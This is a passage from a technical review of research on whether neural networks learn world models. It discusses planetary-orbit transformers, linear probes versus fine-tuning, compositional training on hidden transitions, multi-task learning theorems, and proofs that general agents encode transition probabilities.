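where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to predict the next pair. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when the network feeds its own predictions back in, which can send the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to correct these errors. With the best amount of noise, predicting numbers worked better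 than predicting bins at every training set size they tried.

Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, then fitted linear probes for the force and for the orbit's ellipse (its size, shape and direction). With 100 positions, the probes recovered the ellipse more accurately, with an R² of about 0.998 compared with about 0.9 for the force. With only two positions, they recovered the force more accurately, with an R² of 0.999 compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse.

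Newton's laws explain why two positions favour forces. If a planet moves from r₀ to r₁ in a short time Δt, its next position is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, a, bends it towards the star. A network given only r₀ and r₁ has to compute this bend, which depends on the force.

This works because the star has the same mass in all of their data, whereas the stars in the original study had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun. A star with twice the mass pulls twice as hard on a planet with the same two positions, so the network would need at least one more position to estimate the star's mass before it could predict the next one. The experiment shows that a transformer can represent forces when its inputs make them useful, but it doesn't fully fix the problem with the network in the original study.

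Nor is the ellipse a wrong model of these orbits. Every planet in the data moves in an exact ellipse, and the networks with longer contexts made more accurate predictions. They can use many points to reduce the effect of noise, while a network that sees only two positions has to rely on both. The two descriptions also contain much the same information. For a star whose gravitational strength GM is 1, a planet's speed v and distance r give the ellipse's semi-major axis a (half its longest width) through

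v² = 2/r − 1/a

A planet at distance 1 with speed 1 has a semi-major axis of 1. Converting distance and speed into a semi-major axis is not a linear operation, so a linear probe can recover one description more accurately than the other.

Which description carries over better depends on the new task. The time a planet takes to complete an orbit depends only on a, so ellipses are the better starting point for predicting it. Forces are better if a rocket nudges the planet onto a new path, because a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using positions from the old path. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise further, but this is speculation. Their networks trained on orbits around a single fixed star, so neither could account for a second star.

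*From Kepler to Newton* also overstates its case by saying the underlying law is impossible to learn without such built-in assumptions. The results show which assumptions helped in this experiment, but they don't rule out that more data, a different training task or another architecture would have the same effect.

### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it might destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment to check this. It compared the fine-tuned network's predictions of force with those of a linear probe on the frozen network, using 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution.

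| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The trained network therefore contained much more accessible information about force than one would infer from its fine-tuned version. In the deeper layers, the CKA between activations before and after fine-tuning was below 0.2. The units that changed most became less closely related to the planet's speed and distance, while their relation to the star's mass was unchanged.

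Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star had the same mass in every example, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the choice of examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. The frozen probe still had an average error of 24.5%, and the formula that symbolic regression found for its predictions contained an unexplained remainder as well as a 1/r² term.

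Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original task than it did. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original networks predicted the next state badly, and probes on the frozen networks gave estimates of the gas's energy that had correlations of about 0.2 or less with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. So little information about energy was accessible in the frozen networks that fine-tuning probably added most of it.

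These results mean that a bad score after fine-tuning doesn't show that a network lacks a variable. But a frozen probe tests only whether the variable can be decoded, not whether it shapes new learning. If a network loses track of distance while learning to predict a force that depends on distance, its earlier knowledge has not guided the new learning in the way Vafa and colleagues wanted to test. A developer who needs that knowledge may do better to freeze the network and train a small readout on it.

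### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, avoid both problems by testing a network without a probe or further fine-tuning. They leave some facts about an artificial world out of the training data, then test whether the network can predict them. The missing facts always follow from the training facts and a general rule. For example, if "left" always undoes "right", and left leads from state 2 to state 1, then right must lead from state 1 to state 2.

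Detkov and Thomson's worlds had 1,024 states with arbitrary names, and the networks saw 95% of the transitions between them. They compared ordinary next-state training with compositional training. In next-state training, a network receives a starting state and an action, predicts the next state, and then receives that state before predicting the one after. Compositional training uses the same paths but hides the intermediate states from the input, so the network has to predict where two actions lead without receiving the state reached by the first.

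Under next-state training, the networks learned all the transitions they had seen but did no better than chance on the hidden ones. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks, and for rules such as "left undoes right" or "the order of two actions doesn't matter". Larger transformers and longer training didn't help. Compositional training raised average accuracy to 96% on three kinds of rule, but neither method taught the networks that repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

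Next-state training probably fails because the network always receives the current state, so it can learn each transition separately and never has to combine them. Detkov and Thomson did not study orbits, but the orbit network also received the planet's position at every step, so it may have been able to avoid learning the general law in a similar way.

Even after compositional training, a transformer often failed on hidden transitions that required it to infer another hidden transition first. When trained on pairs of actions in a world where their order didn't matter, it correctly predicted 95% of the hidden transitions that followed directly from those it had seen, but only 49% of those needing two rounds of inference. Accuracy fell to 15% for three rounds and 5% for four. Training on sequences of up to four actions raised the score for two rounds to 95%.

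The researchers then made a similar change when fine-tuning existing language models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. Some sentences named the person in the middle of a chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first kind got about 1% of the hidden facts right. Leaving out the middle person raised accuracy to 73% for grandparents, and to 45% for working out someone's predecessor from a successor or the reverse.

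The result for grandparents depends partly on wording, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" comes close to stating the hidden fact. When Detkov and Thomson removed paths like "parent's parent" from a similar artificial world, compositional training still worked, but accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Neither kind of sentence taught the language models to infer a parent's child from a child's parent. Parents can have several children, and in an artificial family tree, giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child reduced a transformer's accuracy from 99% to 63%.

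## How many tasks it takes

Detkov and Thomson got networks to learn general rules by changing what the networks had to predict. Another approach is to train a network to answer several questions about the same input. Each answer may need only part of the hidden state, but the answers together can determine all of it.

### Two lines fix a point

Suppose the hidden state is a point in a plane, with coordinates x₁ and x₂. A network receives four measurements of the point, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate. Its task is to give the probability that x₁ is above 0.

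The best estimate of the point is the average of the measurements, which has a standard error of 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If the average lies one standard error (0.1) above the boundary, the correct answer is 84%. Anyone who knows that the network answers optimally can work backwards from 84% to a distance of 0.1. The average must therefore lie on the line x₁ = 0.1, but the answer gives no information about x₂.

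A second task, deciding whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0, gives the distance to another boundary. An answer of 97.7% means the average is two standard errors, or 0.2, from that boundary. Only the point at about (0.10, 0.18) fits both answers. If the second boundary were parallel to the first, x₂ would still be unknown.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, extend this argument to D latent variables. They prove that a network's internal state must contain the best estimate of all D variables under three conditions:

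- The network answers at least D yes/no tasks at once. Their boundaries are flat in the space of latent variables, and the directions perpendicular to them span that space.
- The observations contain noise.
- The network gives the correct probability for every task.

The estimate μ is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(σΦ⁻¹(p)/√t + b)

where p is the list of answers, t is the number of measurements and σ is the size of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. Each row of C gives the direction perpendicular to one boundary, and b gives the boundaries' positions. The measurements may reach the network in a scrambled form, such as pictures, as long as no two points look the same.

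A linear probe can approximately recover this estimate. Networks usually turn a score into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ, so the scores are nearly proportional to the distances. If the boundaries are random and the tasks far outnumber the variables, the directions for different variables are also nearly perpendicular.

The number of tasks needed depends on how many independent directions each one supplies. A choice among D + 1 classes can supply D independent log-odds, as many as D yes/no tasks, which is why Reizinger and colleagues needed only one classification task.

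### Why noise helps

Without noise, every correct answer is 0% or 100%, so it shows which side of the boundary the point is on but not how far away it is. Twenty-four lines divide a plane into at most 301 regions. A network could answer all 24 questions perfectly by storing only which region contains the point, without storing its position within that region. Vafidis and colleagues found that a recurrent network formed a continuous two-dimensional map when trained with noise, but not when trained without it.

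The guarantee requires noise, but networks can find the latent variables without it. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi reported that feed-forward networks trained on several tasks develop such representations from noise-free inputs. Vafidis and colleagues later added the theorem and extended the experiments to networks that accumulate evidence over time.

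Even with noise, a network may learn little about points far from a boundary. After 20 measurements with the noise used above, a point 0.3 from a line is 6.7 standard errors away from it. The chance that the point lies on the other side is about one in 100 billion, so moving it slightly hardly changes the loss. Reizinger and colleagues had the same difficulty with tight clusters.

More noise should therefore help, and it did. Recurrent networks trained on three tasks with extra noise represented the hidden point about as well as networks trained on twelve tasks with less noise, even though they got more of the training questions wrong. Training networks to report how much evidence they had for each answer also helped when there were few tasks.

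### Results by number of tasks

In the main experiments, a fixed random network scrambled each measurement into 40 numbers. A recurrent network with 64 units received 20 of these scrambled measurements and then answered all the tasks. Vafidis and colleagues froze the trained network, fitted a linear probe for the hidden point using points from three quadrants of the plane, and tested the probe on the fourth.

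With two latent variables and 24 tasks, the median R² was 0.96 on the unseen quadrant and 0.97 when the probe had trained on all four. Noise in the measurements limits even the ideal estimate to about 0.976. They also varied both the number of tasks and the number of latent variables, D:

| Number of tasks | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than D | Poor recovery | Poor recovery |
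| D or slightly more | Recovery improves, more gradually when D is large | Almost perfect recovery, with nearly perpendicular directions |
| Many more than D | Good recovery, with nearly perpendicular directions | Almost perfect recovery |

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this advantage might explain what they call transformers' unique ability to understand the world. The evidence is thin, because their transformers had one layer and the best answer depended only on the average of the inputs. Attention computes averages easily, as it did for the grid walkers.

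Adding tasks doesn't help if two variables always vary together. With 24 tasks, recovery of the two latent variables stayed excellent until their correlation reached 0.97, and fell sharply when it became perfect. In the coloured-shapes world, where every triangle is red, a network could answer any number of questions about shape and colour from colour alone. Adding a few triangles of other colours would help more than adding many new questions.

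### The same tasks, one at a time

The theorem also requires the network to answer the tasks together. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues gave a recurrent network two tasks: deciding whether x₁ exceeds x₂ and whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0. The two boundaries cross, so answering both would determine the point (x₁, x₂). But the network answered only one question on each trial, indicated by a cue.

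The network formed a one-dimensional memory for each task, each in a different part of its activation space. One probably tracked the difference between the coordinates and the other their sum. The researchers could not decode the full point, even though the network had learned two tasks that together would have determined it. Answering a cued question optimally requires only one distance, so the loss does not reward the network for keeping the other.

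This was a small demonstration, and switching between tasks doesn't always have this effect. In another experiment, the network trained alternately on batches of straight boundaries and batches of curved ones, answering many questions at once within each batch. It still learned the two-dimensional map, with an R² of 0.94 on the unseen quadrant.

### Pictures and categories

Training on several tasks also gave better results in earlier experiments with images. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) took three image datasets with known latent variables and created ten tasks for each. Each task was to predict the output of a random network applied to the true variables. Networks trained on all ten tasks scored higher on standard measures of disentanglement than networks trained on one, and usually higher than the best of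 the ten single-task networks.

A second network could also reconstruct recognisable pictures from the multi-task representations, but its reconstructions from single-task representations were very poor. Each target was a single number that depended on all the variables, so many different pictures could share a target, and a single-task network could predict the target without telling them apart. Results differed between datasets, so it remained unclear whether disentanglement improved performance.

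*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) gets a stronger result by restricting the architecture. It studies discrete variables, such as shape and colour. The network's second-last layer is divided into groups of units. Only the most active unit in each group stays on, so a group of eight units can represent one of eight values.

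They prove that each group represents one variable, and each unit one value, if the groups match the variables in number and size, the tasks are varied enough, and the network gives exact probabilities for every task. The proof covers the case where all variables have the same number of values. It doesn't require noisy inputs because the targets are probabilities, which already carry the graded information that noise supplies in the other theorem.

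The theorem requires at least as many tasks as there are values across all the variables. Five variables with five values each therefore need 25 tasks, far fewer than the 3,125 possible combinations of values. In the experiments, 20 tasks were enough, probably because the fifth value of a variable is present whenever the other four are absent, which leaves only 5 × 4 = 20 independent directions. With fewer than 20 tasks, training did not reach optimal performance.

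Some networks failed even with enough tasks. Three of five networks solved the tasks perfectly with 30 tasks, two of five with 25, and three of five with 20. All the networks that did so also separated the variables. On coloured pictures of simple shapes, three of five networks recovered all 29 values, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. Gutheil and colleagues had to add a penalty on the output weights to get clear results on these pictures.

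The separated variables made new tasks easier to learn. In an experiment with 5,400 possible combinations, a classifier trained on the new representation of 100 examples ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 99.3% of the time. A classifier trained on the original inputs did so 97.3% of the time with 4,400 examples.

### World models in an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the parallel case of an agent that chooses actions. The agent receives a goal and acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every such goal, its chance of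 success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The paper defines a world model as the environment's transition probabilities, the chance P that a given action in one state leads to another. The representation of the Othello board is different because it describes the current state but not how that state changes.

An agent's choices can reveal these probabilities. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability P. An experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 20 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent commits to one goal with its first action. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most five openings is 42% and the chance of at most six is 61%. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 6, and the experimenter can estimate P as 6/20.

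Richens and colleagues prove that for n above 1, the error of such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.075 when n = 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent might have no information that the event can happen.

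The theorem assumes agents that are competent at every goal of up to n sub-goals, but the proof needs this competence only for a small subset of n goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals of every length. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

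Agents that pursue only one-step goals need no such model, even though they can face many goals, one for every set of states they might be asked to reach next. An agent's choice of one action over another shows only that the chosen action is at least as likely to succeed. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 10% and 5%. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, so they put no limit on any single probability. If the agent instead reported its chance of success, a one-step goal would be enough. The number of tasks therefore matters less than how much information each answer gives.

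*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe the state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two goals succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, though its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of 101 sub-goals.

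Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. An experimenter could let the agent choose between two goals, either that the door opens on the next push or that it stays shut on each of the next m pushes. If a perfect agent prefers the second goal when m = 3 and the first when m = 4, P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if all states look identical, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has done so. Since the agent has unlimited time, it can act at random after its first choice and still do as well as possible, so all its knowledge of the environment lies in that first choice. Cifuentes points out that the agent would not need to know the hidden world if the goals referred only to what it can observe.

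These theorems show that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but not that the agent stores those probabilities in one place or uses them to plan.

### Do more tasks make networks agree?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their arguments is that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more tasks should have fewer ways to differ.

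The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues supports a version of this argument. If two networks answer enough varied questions optimally, a linear probe can recover the same latent variables from both. They conclude that the diversity of the tasks drives convergence. If so, networks should come to represent the same parts of the world, namely those their tasks depend on. If none of the tasks depends on an object's position, the networks' representations could match perfectly and all leave it out.

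Similarity between networks doesn't show that training on many tasks caused it. Xie and colleagues trained some networks only to estimate distance and others on every target, and the first group matched recordings from macaque brains nearly as well as the second. Similarity scores can also be high when two networks share only one dominant variable, as in the earlier CKA example. A better test would vary the number of independent tasks, keep the data fixed, and check which variables a probe can recover. Vafidis and colleagues ran this test on artificial data, and their results support the argument about tasks in that setting.

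The argument also assumes near-perfect answers. As Nielsen and colleagues proved, almost equal output probabilities don't guarantee similar features.

### Is next-token prediction one task or many?

There is some support for describing a language model as either a single-task or a multitask learner. It trains on one objective, but Alec Radford and colleagues titled their 2019 paper on GPT-2 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

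GPT-2 gives a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. The odds of any token against a fixed reference token are a graded answer to whether that token, rather than the reference, comes next, so a single prediction contains tens of thousands of answers about the same text. Vafidis and colleagues think the training loss of language models fits their framework well, because predictions of different words all depend on a shared meaning. They leave applying their theorem to next-token prediction for future work.

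However, many of these answers may depend on the same few variables. The walker on a line had three possible moves, but predicting them didn't require telling the inner positions apart. Predicting the next word in a text also tends to require one fact about the subject at a time. The word after "Marie Curie was born in" depends on her birthplace and hardly at all on what she studied, which matters in other sentences. This resembles the experiment with cued tasks, in which the network learned a separate solution for each task.

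So the answer depends on the variable. The language, tone and topic of a text change the odds of thousands of words at almost every position. For variables like these, next-token prediction works like many tasks, although nobody has shown that the tasks meet the theorem's conditions. Othello is similar, since each prediction covers the legality of 60 possible moves on the same board. A taxi route offers only a few possible turns at each intersection, which may be one reason the taxi networks learned a less coherent map.

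If a model needs a fact only to complete a particular sentence about it, next-token prediction is closer to a single cued task. Variety in the text helps only if other sentences require the model to combine that fact with others. Detkov and Thomson's sentences that named every person in a family chain gave language models little reason to combine facts.
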